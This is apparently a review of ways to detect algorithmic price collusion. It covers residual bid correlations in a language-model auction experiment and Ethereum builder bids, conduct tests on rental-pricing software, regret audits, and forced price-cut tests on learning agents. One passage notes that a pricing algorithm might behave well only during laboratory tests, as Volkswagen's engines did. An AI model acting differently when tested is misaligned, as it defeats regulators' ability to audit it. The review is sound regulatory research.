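The correlation that remains between two firms' bids depends heavily on which predictors the investigator controls for. Suppose two competing firms bid on a series of orders without colluding. Each bid moves up or down by 10 depending on the size of the order, by 5 depending on its urgency, and by 4 for reasons unique to the firm, and these influences are unrelated to each other. Their variances are 100, 25 and 16, so the raw bids have a correlation of 125/141, or 0.89. If the investigator controls for size but doesn't know about urgency, the correlation is 25/41, or 0.61, and the investigator would wrongly accuse the firms of collusion. Controlling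 for both size and urgency brings the correlation to zero.

However, controlling for more can hide the effect of a shared model. If two firms run the same model and it habitually underbids on large, urgent orders, a sufficiently flexible prediction of each firm's bids will include that pattern, and subtracting the prediction will remove it. The residuals then look independent, although the firms share a mistake that they might not have made with different software.

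### Twenty language models in an auction

Xin Xu and co-authors applied this method to language models in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*. They gave each of twenty models, from nineteen developers, three different deployment prompts, as if three firms had each deployed it. In an auction where the highest bid wins, these sixty agents bid on the same invented orders for 200 rounds at each of five sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At zero, the model almost always picks the most probable word.

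Each order had six features, including its size, its urgency and the number of competing bidders. The researchers compared three sets of predictors. For the strictest, they added squares and combinations of the features and predicted each bid from a formula fitted to other rounds, so that overfitting could not create a correlation. These are the average leftover correlations at a temperature of 0.3:

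| Predictors | Same model, different prompts | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | +0.110 | +0.023 |
| All six features | +0.059 | +0.000 |
| All six, with squares and combinations | +0.053 | +0.0001 |

Better predictors eliminate the correlation between different models but only halve the correlation between deployments of the same model. The +0.053 is an average, with a 95 percent interval of 0.030 to 0.078, and the figures for individual developers vary widely, from −0.05 to +0.17.

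A correlation of 0.053 is very small. If two bidders' leftover bids are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, adding the second bidder raises the seller's expected price by 5.64 when the leftover bids are independent and by 5.49 when their correlation is 0.053. The experiment could detect the correlation by averaging over sixty pairs, but an investigator with a single pair of firms would need about 1,400 rounds for an even chance of detecting it at the 5 percent level. Xu and colleagues treat the experiment as evidence that the effect exists, not as an estimate of its size.

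The link weakens as temperature rises. With the strictest predictors, the results for deployments of the same model are:

| Temperature | Correlation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.070 | −0.025 to 0.154 |
| 0.3 | +0.053 | 0.030 to 0.078 |
| 0.6 | +0.009 | −0.025 to 0.031 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to 0.014 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to 0.015 |

The interval excludes zero only at temperature 0.3, so the headline result looks more fragile than it does on its own. The downward trend has better support. When the researchers shuffled the temperature labels within each developer, only about two shuffles in a thousand produced a slope as steep as the real one.

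Xu and his co-authors suggest that a regulator could require higher temperatures. Some firms may already use them, because the default was 1.0 for all four providers in Lee's pricing experiment, and the GPT-5 models accepted no other value. But a firm that wants reproducible prices has a reason to lower the temperature where it can. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) analyze a theoretical market in which two sellers use the same model and its developer keeps retraining it. They find a threshold for how closely the model's outputs follow its internal preference for high prices. Below the threshold, the market ends up competitive. Configuring the model for reproducibility can push it above the threshold and lead to collusion.

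### Evidence from other tasks

The bidding experiment appears to have no published replication. The closest independent check is *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), in which Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues asked 16 language models to name any city, colour, flower and so on. Two independent runs of the same model gave the same answer 58 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for two different models and 14 percent for two people. When the researchers rewarded answers that differed, the rates fell to 27, 9 and 4 percent. Raising the temperature also reduced agreement. These findings point in the same direction as both bidding results, although naming a flower is a very different task from pricing an order.

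Other studies find much higher correlations between different models than Xu and his co-authors did. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Xu and his co-authors explain the difference by saying that competent forecasters all approach the same truth, whereas bidding has no right answer.

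At least part of the 0.77 correlation between the models' errors has a simpler explanation. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and guess independently around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the guesses 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. We can therefore infer little from a correlation of 0.77 about whether the models share biases.

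Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem on multiple-choice questions by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one set of 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Agreement was somewhat higher between models from the same company, and also higher between more accurate models, even from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 language-model judges to check product labels, reports error correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

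These results make it doubtful that different models are generally independent. The near-zero correlation in the auction was measured after the investigator removed every response to the order's features. Two firms with different models may still respond to those features in the same way, and the test will not flag that as collusion.

A shared model is ambiguous evidence of collusion. A firm may choose a popular model because it works well, without knowing that its rival uses it, or because its rival uses it. Either choice could produce the same leftover correlation in prices. Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, use a theoretical model to show that consumers are worse off when pricing algorithms are more correlated. They also find that firms have more reason to give up some accuracy for coordination as buyers become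 more sensitive to price. An investigator could therefore learn more about a firm's motives from evidence that it passed over a more accurate model for the one its competitors used than from the correlation.

### Honest correlation in a real auction

Xu and colleagues studied how correlated real bidders are on Ethereum, a public blockchain that adds one block of transactions every 12 seconds. Specialised firms called builders assemble candidate blocks and bid to have theirs used. The proposer, the participant whose turn it is to add a block, normally takes the highest bid. The intermediaries that pass on the bids also publish them, under names that stay the same across auctions. The data cover 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days.

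The researchers wanted a threshold that only 5 percent of honest pairs would exceed. After they removed pairs known to share an operator, the threshold was 0.81. When they also removed pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same moment, it fell to 0.50. That second step assumes that such pairs share infrastructure, so 0.50 is too low if some of them are real competitors. In another version of the analysis, removing the pairs known to share an operator lowered the threshold only from 0.916 to 0.905.

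More data does not solve the problem. If all honest pairs were independent, their measured correlations would differ from zero only by chance, and the 5 percent threshold would be about 1.645/√N for N rounds, or 0.16 after 100 rounds and 0.016 after 10,000. But if 5 of 100 honest pairs have true correlations above 0.60 because those firms see the same information, the threshold has to be about 0.60. More rounds reduce the typical error in measuring a correlation of 0.60, from about 0.06 after 100 rounds to about 0.006 after 10,000, but the threshold stays near 0.60.

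In the auction data, the threshold depends little on sample size. Xu et al. computed it from samples of different sizes for 55 pairs with at least 3,000 rounds in common. Increasing the sample from 100 rounds to 3,000 lowered the threshold only from 0.910 to 0.893. When they shuffled the bids to destroy any real relationship, the same increase lowered it from 0.153 to 0.028.

Honest builders have good reasons to bid alike. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of Ethereum's block market, most builders have access to the same key transactions. When a valuable transaction arrives, the block becomes worth more to all of them, and they raise their bids. Public predictors explained only a little over half of the variance in bids across builders, so the unexplained variance probably still reflects much of this shared information. As with any comparison group, undetected collusion among the remaining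 pairs would also have raised the threshold.

A screen set this high can miss a lot. In a simulation based on the auction data, two bidders with a correlation of 0.50 cost proposers 0.46 percent of their revenue, and a group of five cost them 4.6 percent. If a shared model added only 0.05 to the correlation between two firms, as in the language-model experiment, the screen would not distinguish them from honest pairs.

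### One operator behind several bidders

The five most suspicious pairs in the auction had correlations as high as 0.992 and almost never outbid each other for the lead, because one operator was running both identities in each pair. This is lawful. The same practice exists on the Binance chain, where *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) reports that nine builder brands together operate more than 35 builders.

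The leftover correlation identifies pairs that share an operator quite well, with an AUROC of 0.951 against the known operator labels. At a threshold of 0.80, it finds 23 of the 24 labelled pairs with a false-positive rate of 5.4 percent. These labels mark pairs that share an operator, not pairs that colluded. The 24 pairs come from only six operators, so the interval on the AUROC is wide, from 0.754 to 0.993.

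### Counting decision-makers instead

Xu and colleagues conclude that a regulator should count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to distinguish a conspiracy from one operator with several names. They measure this number with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, treating each bidder's share of the highest bids as its market share. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration.

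| How bidders are grouped | Groups | Herfindahl index | Equivalent equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity separately | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| By known operator | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| By known operator and similar bidding | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

The reduction from 15 firms to about 4 is a useful finding that doesn't require proof of a conspiracy, but it rests on a single day of data. The labels covered only 24 of the 48 builders active that day, and one of the two labelling methods could identify a builder only through blocks it had won. Coverage was worse over more days because the longer dataset recorded few of the winning blocks.

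Grouping by similar bidding is less reliable. Used without labels, it raised the index by 42 to 143 percent, depending on the settings. At one threshold it split a single operator's five identities and merged two operators that the labels kept apart. The problem is again that honest competitors' bids can also be correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses a standard formula for the effective number of independent voters, in which k voters with an average correlation of r count as k/(1 + (k − 1)r). Applied to bidders, two identities with the 0.906 correlation typical of a common operator count as 1.05, and two deployments of one language model at 0.053 count as 1.90. But two honest competitors at 0.50 would count as only 1.33, although they are two separate firms. Ownership records or mandatory disclosure would give a more trustworthy count.

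It is also unclear how much of this applies to AI pricing. The block builders do not run language models, and Xu and his co-authors acknowledge that they connect the two halves of their study by argument, not measurement. The auction shows how high honest correlation can be in one unusual market, where bidders value nearly the same thing. The threshold could be much lower in a market for shoes or hotel rooms, and an investigator would have to measure it there.

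Even an accurate count of independent decision-makers would not show whether prices are competitive, because independent decision-makers can still learn to avoid undercutting each other. A low correlation between their residual bids doesn't rule that out. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two patient language-model agents set prices 22 percent above the competitive level. Replacing one with a smaller model left the increase at 21 percent, while giving one agent less data about its rival's past prices cut it to 7 percent. Lee found no significant difference overall between markets that mixed models from different providers and markets that used a single model, but mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets for the same models.

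## Comparing a seller's prices with its own best response

An accurate count of independent decision-makers doesn't show whether each one is competing. A more direct check is to work out what a self-interested competitor would have charged and compare that with the seller's actual price. Economists do this with a conduct test, which checks whether observed prices fit firms maximising their own profit or their joint profit. Computer scientists have proposed a regret audit, which needs only one seller's records and no model of demand.

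### How a conduct test works

The investigator first estimates demand, including how many customers a seller loses when it raises its price and how many of them go to each rival. A firm that cares only about its own profit counts all of these customers as lost. Firms that price jointly don't mind losing customers to each other, so they choose a larger markup over cost. The demand estimate implies a markup for each kind of pricing, and subtracting that markup from the observed price gives the cost the seller must have had if it priced that way.

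In the standard simulated market, the markup over cost is μ/(1 − q) if each firm maximizes its own profit and μ/(1 − nq) if the firms maximize joint profit, where n is the number of firms and q is each firm's share of buyers. When two firms both charge 1.78, these markups are 0.43 and 1.46, which imply costs of 1.35 and 0.32. The true cost is 1, so both assumptions are wrong, because the firms are colluding imperfectly. An investigator who doesn't know the cost can't tell from the price which assumption is closer.

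To choose between them, the investigator needs something that affects markups but not costs, which economists call an excluded instrument. The number of sellers might serve. Suppose the true cost is 1 in two cities, one with two sellers and one with four:

| | Two sellers | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| **If the sellers collude perfectly, price** | 1.93 | 2.05 |
| Cost implied by own-profit pricing | 1.53 | 1.75 |
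| Cost implied by joint-profit pricing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **If the sellers compete, price** | 1.47 | 1.33 |
| Cost implied by own-profit pricing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cost implied by joint-profit pricing | −2.9 | −13.4 |

If the sellers are colluding, the own-profit assumption implies that costs are 0.21 higher in the city with more sellers, for no apparent reason. If they are competing, the joint-profit assumption implies negative costs, which is absurd. Real costs vary from place to place, so the investigator tests whether the implied costs are correlated with the instrument and favours the assumption that gives the weaker correlation.

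The test works only if the instrument is unrelated to costs. If the city with four sellers also has more expensive land, the prices that look collusive in the table could be competitive. The test also compares only the assumptions the investigator chooses, and the one that fits best may still describe the market poorly.

### The rental-software study

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, ran a conduct test on American landlords who use software to set rents. For most of the study period, the dominant products were YieldStar, from the property-software company RealPage, and LRO, from its competitor Rainmaker. RealPage bought LRO in December 2017 but seems to have kept the two systems separate for at least the next two years. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024 over alleged coordination between landlords, and the case was settled in November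 2025.

RealPage's software recommends a rent for each apartment, and managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of its recommendations. RealPage says it uses pooled rent data to estimate how tenants respond to price. Outsiders don't know whether the software calculates the best rent for each building separately or for all its customers together.

The researchers had annual rents and occupancy rates for apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019, covering 7.2 million apartments by the final year. They used archived industry surveys, press releases and social media to identify which management companies used each product and when they adopted it. Their count of 2.42 million apartments priced by software in 2019 is close to the 2.55 million implied by RealPage's disclosures. Having these records of adoption is a clear advantage over the German petrol study, which had to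 infer adoption from changes in pricing behaviour.

Software can also change rents by helping landlords respond faster to the market. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords who used it charged less than similar landlords without it and had fewer empty apartments. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more empty apartments. Joint pricing would raise rents in both bad and good years, so the recession result is good evidence that the software made rents more responsive. The recovery result is consistent with either joint pricing or more responsive rents.

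Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods and found that where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Faster responses alone can't explain this pattern, because they should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. Higher costs could explain it if they happened to be concentrated where the software was popular, so the researchers also ran a conduct test.

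For that, they estimated a model of how households in ten cities choose between apartments, allowing for differences in income, family size and other characteristics. Before the acquisition, the test favoured joint-profit over own-profit pricing among YieldStar users and, separately, among LRO users. It found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products. This contrast is perhaps the most persuasive part of the study, because hidden costs in places where pricing software is popular with landlords should have produced a similar pattern across the two products. The contrast isn't conclusive, since weak coordination across products could fail to reach significance.

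Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that the difference between joint-profit and own-profit markups was $25 per apartment per month in 2019. They put the national total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month on the 4.2 million apartments they cite comes to $1.26 billion.

### How much the estimate depends on demand and costs

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) reached a much larger figure, partly from the same research. It tried to separate the effect of coordination from any benefits of the software. It estimated that coordination added $70 a month to rents in buildings that used the software, or $3.8 billion in 2023, according to a summary by the housing advocacy group NLIHC, *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*.

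The council took two elasticities from a 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. A 1 percent rent increase reduces a single building's demand by 4.79 percent, but if all buildings raise rents together, their demand falls by only 1.93 percent. Under the usual pricing formula, the markup is 21 percent of the rent in the first case and 52 percent in the second. The council assumed that landlords fall between these extremes, depending on how many use the software. Its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) acknowledges that the calculation holds the elasticities constant as rents change. Tenants usually become more sensitive to price as rents rise, so the $70 estimate is probably too high, although it also covers a later year.

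Costs are harder to handle because a landlord who rents an empty apartment today gives up the chance to rent it next month for more. According to an article published by PYMNTS, the researchers Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue that this option value, together with the fixed number of apartments, changes how landlords price. When nearby buildings are almost full, they have little room for tenants whom a rent increase drives away, so landlords gain less from coordinating. The researchers think this could explain why the $25 estimate is so small.

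A conduct test that omits the option value of waiting for a better tenant could wrongly attribute higher rents to joint pricing. If the software is better than human managers at recognising when waiting is worthwhile, its users would charge more and leave more apartments empty, as they would if they were coordinating. This could explain the whole result only if the value of waiting were related to how many neighbours use the same product, and it isn't obvious why it would be.

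Pooled data is another possible explanation. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, that sharing information can change prices even when every landlord maximises its own profit. They are developing a model to separate this effect from collusion. The pairwise test in the earlier study does not include information sharing as an alternative.

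Calder-Wang and Kim say they do not detect an act of coordination or assess whether anyone broke the law. They had no access to the algorithms, so they can't explain how joint pricing arose. That explanation matters more for independent pricing agents than for landlords with a common software provider. Two agents may keep prices high because each would punish the other for a cut, while another two may do so because they never learned that a cut would be profitable. Both pairs can charge the same prices and face the same costs, in which case a conduct test gives the same result for both.

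### Two ways to measure regret

A regret audit uses the seller's own sales records instead of a demand model. The auditor estimates how much more the seller could have earned by charging different prices, assuming its rivals had acted the same way.

The simpler version is best-in-hindsight regret, which compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the single best price in every round. Calibrated regret allows a different replacement for each price the seller used. If u(p) is the profit from charging p in a given round, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another, then

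calibrated regret = the largest possible average of u(σ(price charged)) − u(price charged)

where the average is over all rounds and the auditor chooses the σ that makes it largest.

For example, a seller with no costs can charge 1, 2 or 3. It knows in advance whether a round will be quiet or busy, and charges 1 in quiet rounds and 3 in busy ones.

| Round | Demand | Price charged | Profit | Profit at 1 | Profit at 2 | Profit at 3 |
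|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | quiet | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | busy | 3 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| 3 | busy | 3 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 | quiet | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | quiet | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | busy | 3 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| 7 | busy | 3 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| 8 | busy | 3 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| 9 | quiet | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | busy | 3 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| **Total** | | | **96** | **84** | **92** | **72** |

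The best single price is 2, which would have earned 92. The seller earned 96, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. But it could have earned 2 more in each of the six busy rounds by charging 2 instead of 3. Its calibrated regret is therefore 12 in total, or 1.2 per round.

Hartline and colleagues use a similar example to show how a colluding seller could pass the weaker test. The seller recognises buyers who won't pay much and gives them a discount, while charging everyone else the collusive price. The profit from the discounts hides the profit it gives up by not undercutting its rival.

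### Steering a seller to high prices

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* shows that the weaker test can fail even when sellers have no special information about buyers. This happens with mean-based algorithms, which include several standard learning methods. These algorithms almost always charge the price that would have earned the most in total so far, so they can react slowly when the market changes.

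Suppose a mean-based seller with no costs can charge 4, 5 or 6. For 100 rounds its rival prices high, and the three prices would earn 9, 11 and 12 per round. The seller charges 6. The rival then cuts its price, and the three prices would now earn 8, 7 and 5. The seller's best reply is now 4, but it charges 6 for another 50 rounds, until the total profit that 5 would have earned over all rounds catches up with the total for 6. It then charges 5 for 150 rounds, until the total for 4 catches up.

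The seller earned 2,500 over these 300 rounds. It would have earned the same by always charging 4 or always charging 5, so its best-in-hindsight regret is zero. Its calibrated regret is 0.5 per round, because it would have earned 1 more by charging 4 in each of the 150 rounds when it charged 5. The rival competed against a seller that charged too much.

The paper proves that in some markets a rival that sets out to exploit the learner can use this slowness to keep both sellers' prices above the competitive level for a fixed share of all rounds. Both sellers earn more than they could under competition, and their best-in-hindsight regret shrinks towards zero over time. Bichler and colleagues prove that when every seller uses a mean-based algorithm, prices in several standard markets converge to the Nash price or one next to it. An audit still has to use calibrated regret, because a seller that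 deliberately exploits a rival's algorithm to keep prices high could pass a test based on best-in-hindsight regret.

### From sales records to a verdict

The auditor needs a log of the price charged in each round, the resulting sales, and the probability that the algorithm would choose each price. The log doesn't show what the seller would have sold at other prices, so the auditor has to estimate those sales. If the algorithm had a 5 percent chance of charging 1.60 and did charge it, the auditor multiplies that round's sales by 20 to account for the rounds in which it charged something else. These estimates are very noisy in any one round but correct on average.

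The method can't estimate sales at a price the seller never charges. The original audit by Hartline and colleagues therefore required the algorithm to give every price a positive probability in every round. A seller could comply by occasionally picking a price at random. With ten possible prices and a minimum probability of 1 percent for each, it would pick at random in 10 percent of rounds.

Some sellers have reasonable objections to this, since they may want to charge 2.99 and never 3.00, or know that certain prices would lose money. The 2025 version lets them leave prices out, but the auditor then assumes that each untried price would have sold as much as the records allow. Demand can't rise with price, so the most it could have sold is what the seller sold at the nearest lower price it tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought. Regret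 calculated this way is called pessimistic regret, and it is the highest regret consistent with the records.

Suppose a seller with a cost of 1 has charged only two prices, selling to 50 percent of buyers at 1.40 and 40 percent at 1.60. Its profit per buyer is 0.20 at the lower price and 0.24 at the higher one. The auditor assumes that 1.50 would also have sold to 50 percent, for a profit of 0.25, which adds only a little regret. But the auditor also assumes that 1.35 would have sold to everyone, for a profit of 0.35. The seller can correct that assumption only by trying a lower price. A seller that avoids price cuts will therefore find it hard to pass, whether it is colluding or just never explored them.

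The auditor often doesn't know the seller's cost either, so it sets a range of possible costs and uses the one most favorable to the seller, which is the one that gives the lowest regret. This lowest value is the seller's plausible regret. The auditor then adds a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is a chosen level of regret, and fails otherwise.

With enough data, a seller whose pessimistic regret at its true cost is at most r will pass with high probability. A seller whose pessimistic regret is at least 2r at every cost in the range will fail with the same probability. The audit gives no guarantee for sellers in between.

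With ten prices no higher than 1, r = 0.01, a minimum probability of 1 percent for each price, and a 5 percent error rate, the guarantee requires about 170 billion rounds of data. Until about 42 billion rounds, the error margin alone is above 2r, so even a seller with an estimated regret of zero would fail. A seller that changed its price every second would need more than 1,300 years to reach 42 billion rounds. Using fewer prices more often reduces the error margin, but leaves more prices untried and so tends to raise pessimistic regret. The paper concedes that the requirement is large and suggests using the audit in online markets with very frequent transactions. The audit seems unlikely to work even there without a much more efficient estimator.

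### Who fails and who passes

A high regret score doesn't show why a seller failed to choose a better price. *Refined* demonstrates this with two simulated Q-learning sellers whose costs are 0.10 and 0.20. They have no memory of past prices, so neither can punish the other. After a million rounds, they usually charge 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret, calculated from its true cost, is about 0.012 per round. This is double the example threshold of 0.006, so the seller fails the test even though its high price comes from poor learning.

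The same seller passes if the auditor is less certain about its cost. At an assumed cost of 0.30, its estimated regret is only about 0.003. (These comparisons leave out the error margin, which after a million rounds would be more than 0.15, so under the full rule the seller would fail either way.)

Sellers can also have regret because of bad luck. Suppose a competing seller's usual price and one alternative are equally profitable on average, but the difference in profit between them in any one round has a standard deviation of 0.30. After 100 rounds, the alternative will look better about half the time, and the seller's average regret will be about 0.012. After 10,000 rounds, it will be about 0.0012. Two firms colluding at 1.78 in the standard market each have a regret of 0.032. A threshold between the competing and colluding sellers' regret could separate them if the auditor has data from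 enough rounds and demand does not change in ways the seller could not have foreseen.

A seller can even fail the audit by charging too little. If one firm in the standard market charges the Nash price of 1.473 and the other charges 1.30, the cheaper firm gives up 0.031 in profit per round, almost the same regret as a colluding firm. The auditor would clear it only if the range of possible costs extended down to about 0.60. An audit that counted only replacements with lower prices would avoid penalising discounts, but the published audits count replacements in both directions.

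### Should high regret be illegal in itself?

American antitrust law treats some conduct, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, so a court need not examine its effects. Courts judge most other conduct under the rule of reason, weighing its purpose and effects. Hartline and his co-authors propose a per se rule under which any seller using a pricing algorithm would have to pass the audit.

Hartline and colleagues mainly argue that complying with the rule should be easy. Algorithms with low calibrated regret already exist, and a seller can use one successfully whatever its rivals do. Firms use pricing software to make money, so they have no good business reason to choose an algorithm that optimises badly. The rule would also give courts a clear standard that doesn't depend on intentions or source code. They prefer deployment records to laboratory tests partly because an algorithm might behave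 well only during tests, as Volkswagen's engines did in emissions tests.

This argument would be stronger if the audit needed less data, because a small seller could currently comply and still be unable to prove it. Uncertainty about costs is also a problem for a rule meant to avoid detailed inquiries. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* accepts that an auditor who knows little about costs would have to investigate which costs are reasonable, and that such an investigation belongs under the rule of reason.

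People also disagree about what the rule should prohibit. A firm fails the audit if it keeps its price high in its own interest because it expects a cut to provoke its rival. Hartline and colleagues accept this consequence because they regard algorithms that take such responses into account as a problem for competition. Courts have generally tolerated this kind of pricing by humans, so a per se rule would hold software to a stricter standard. That may be a good policy, but it needs a better justification than the claim that high-regret sellers are simply making mistakes. A more modest policy would exempt sellers who pass the audit from further investigation, without treating those who fail as guilty.

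### When a seller without regret still charges high prices

A seller can pass the audit in a market where prices are far above the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens in the case mentioned earlier, where one seller learns and the other draws its prices from a fixed high distribution. The first seller commits to a learning algorithm with vanishing regret, and the second then looks for the most profitable way to price against it. Both are guaranteed a constant fraction of monopoly revenue as long as the second seller does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, which it can do without reacting to the first seller.

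In a simple case, all buyers go to the cheaper seller, supplying them costs nothing, and the monopoly price is 1. Suppose the second seller never charges less than 0.37, and its price exceeds any given p above 0.37 with probability 0.37/p. The learner then earns 0.37 on average at any price from 0.37 to just under 1. For example, it wins 74 percent of the time at 0.50 and 37 percent just below 1. A slight change to the distribution makes the highest of these prices the most profitable, so the learner settles there. The second seller undercuts it in the other 63 percent of rounds and also averages about 0.37 per round overall. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

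The constants in the formal proofs are small, but the researchers' numerical results support a figure of about 0.74. They also show that if the learner has vanishing calibrated regret, the second seller can use a fixed distribution under which neither seller has a reason to switch algorithms. This contradicts the common view among economists that high prices require either threats or a failure to optimise.

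An audit would find nothing wrong with the learner, which is charging the best price against the distribution it faces, but it would find high regret for the second seller. When the second seller charges 0.50, it could have charged almost 1 and won the same customers, so it would fail the audit whatever cost the auditor assumed. It charges 0.50 anyway because if it always charged just under the learner's price, the learner would gradually cut its price and the arrangement would collapse.

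*Refined* therefore argues that the audit still prevents this outcome, as long as it covers every seller. If all sellers have vanishing calibrated regret, prices in these markets must become competitive. A regulator that audits only the learner, or only the firm that attracted a complaint, could clear that seller while buyers keep paying the high price. The case would also be hard to detect by forcing the learner to cut its price and watching for retaliation, because the second seller would keep drawing its prices from the same distribution.

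## Forcing a price change in a sandbox and reading the response

An investigator who obtains the pricing software can run copies of it in a simulated market, force one agent to cut its price, and watch how the other responds. Sales records can't show how a rival would have responded to a price cut that nobody made. This forced-deviation test comes from the 2020 experiments by Calvano and colleagues. They suggested that authorities and courts could demand firms' algorithms and test them in a replica of the industry, which was never possible with human managers.

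### How the test works

1. Freeze both agents by switching off learning and random experimentation, so that each always gives the same answer to the same recent prices.
2. Let them play until prices settle at a constant level or in a repeating cycle. Frick allows 50 rounds for this.
3. Force one agent to charge a lower price for a single round. The usual choice is the price that would earn it the most in that round if the rival's price stayed the same.
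4. Release the agent and record both prices until the old ones return, or for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Add up the agent's profits from the round of the cut onwards, giving each round δ times the weight of the one before, and subtract what it would have earned without the cut.
6. Repeat the test with the other agent and, if prices cycle, from each point in the cycle.

Suppose two agents in the standard market have settled at 1.78, and the investigator forces one of them to cut its price to 1.61. In the next round both charge the Nash price, and then they climb back together. With δ = 0.95, the cutter's profits are:

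| Round | Cutter's price | Rival's price | Cutter's profit | Change from 0.323 | Discounted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.78 | 0.355 | +0.032 | +0.032 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | −0.100 | −0.095 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0.262 | −0.061 | −0.055 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.296 | −0.027 | −0.024 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | | **−0.142** |

The cut does not pay. The cutter loses 2.2 percent of the 6.46 in discounted profit that it would otherwise have earned.

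The answer also depends on δ, because the same price path would make the cut profitable if δ were below about 0.27. Investigators should therefore use the agent's own δ, but some agents don't have one. Frick's agents maximise average profit without discounting, and Frick applies a δ of 0.95 afterwards to make some of the results comparable with earlier work.

### The original experiment

Calvano and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 pairs of Q-learning agents. More than 95 percent of the forced cuts were unprofitable. The researchers also tried every other cut the price grid allowed, with similar results. Prices usually recovered after five to seven rounds, and the cut cost the agent 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit on average. Five-round cuts produced much the same pattern.

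They concluded that the agents had learned to punish price cuts. By Dorner's standard, a response that costs the responder money would be better evidence of punishment, and this experiment's figures are ambiguous on that point. Both agents had been charging 1.78. When one was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. After a small cut to 1.74, the most profitable reply to that price would have been 1.59, so the rival priced below it. After a large cut to 1.43, the most profitable reply would have been about 1.46, so the rival priced above it. A rule meant to punish would more plausibly treat large cuts more harshly than small ones.

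### When demand is random

With constant demand, frozen agents follow a single path after a cut, so one run is enough. If demand varies and the agents respond to it, the same cut can lead to many different paths. Suppose a cut lowers an agent's discounted profit by 0.14 on average, but random demand makes the result vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1. The cut would appear profitable in about 44 percent of runs. Averaging 1,000 runs reduces the standard error to about 0.03, which is small enough to show that the cut loses money. Using the same demand sequence in the runs with and without the cut removes more of the noise.

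In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) simulated two Q-learning agents selling identical products. Demand in each round was equally likely to be high or low, and the agents could see it before choosing a price. Ye ran 1,000 simulations of each price cut, holding fixed its size, the agent that made it and the demand at that moment. Each simulation ran until the agents returned to their usual pricing, and Ye compared the profits with those from continuing without the cut.

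With δ = 0.96, the agents most often settled on one constant price for both levels of demand. In those sessions, the smallest possible cut was profitable 17 percent of the time when demand was low and 31 percent of the time when it was high. An agent that undercuts on an identical product wins the whole market, so a cut gains more when demand is high. An investigator who forced cuts only when demand was low would therefore overestimate how well the agents' responses protect the high price. Larger cuts were profitable less often, and cuts of every size lost money on average.

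Prices also recovered more abruptly in Ye's experiment than in the original one. They stayed low for some time, often at the competitive level, until the agents reached a combination of prices from which both jumped straight back to the old price. Gradual recovery is therefore not a reliable sign of collusion among Q-learning agents.

### The same pattern without a punisher

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined whether the drop and return in prices shows that agents punish each other. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents for 2 million rounds each in the standard market, froze them, and repeated the original test, with the same result. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and both agents later returned to their old pricing in 1,006. The forced cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 percent. On average, it raised profit by 0.035 in the first round and reduced it by 0.208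 afterwards.

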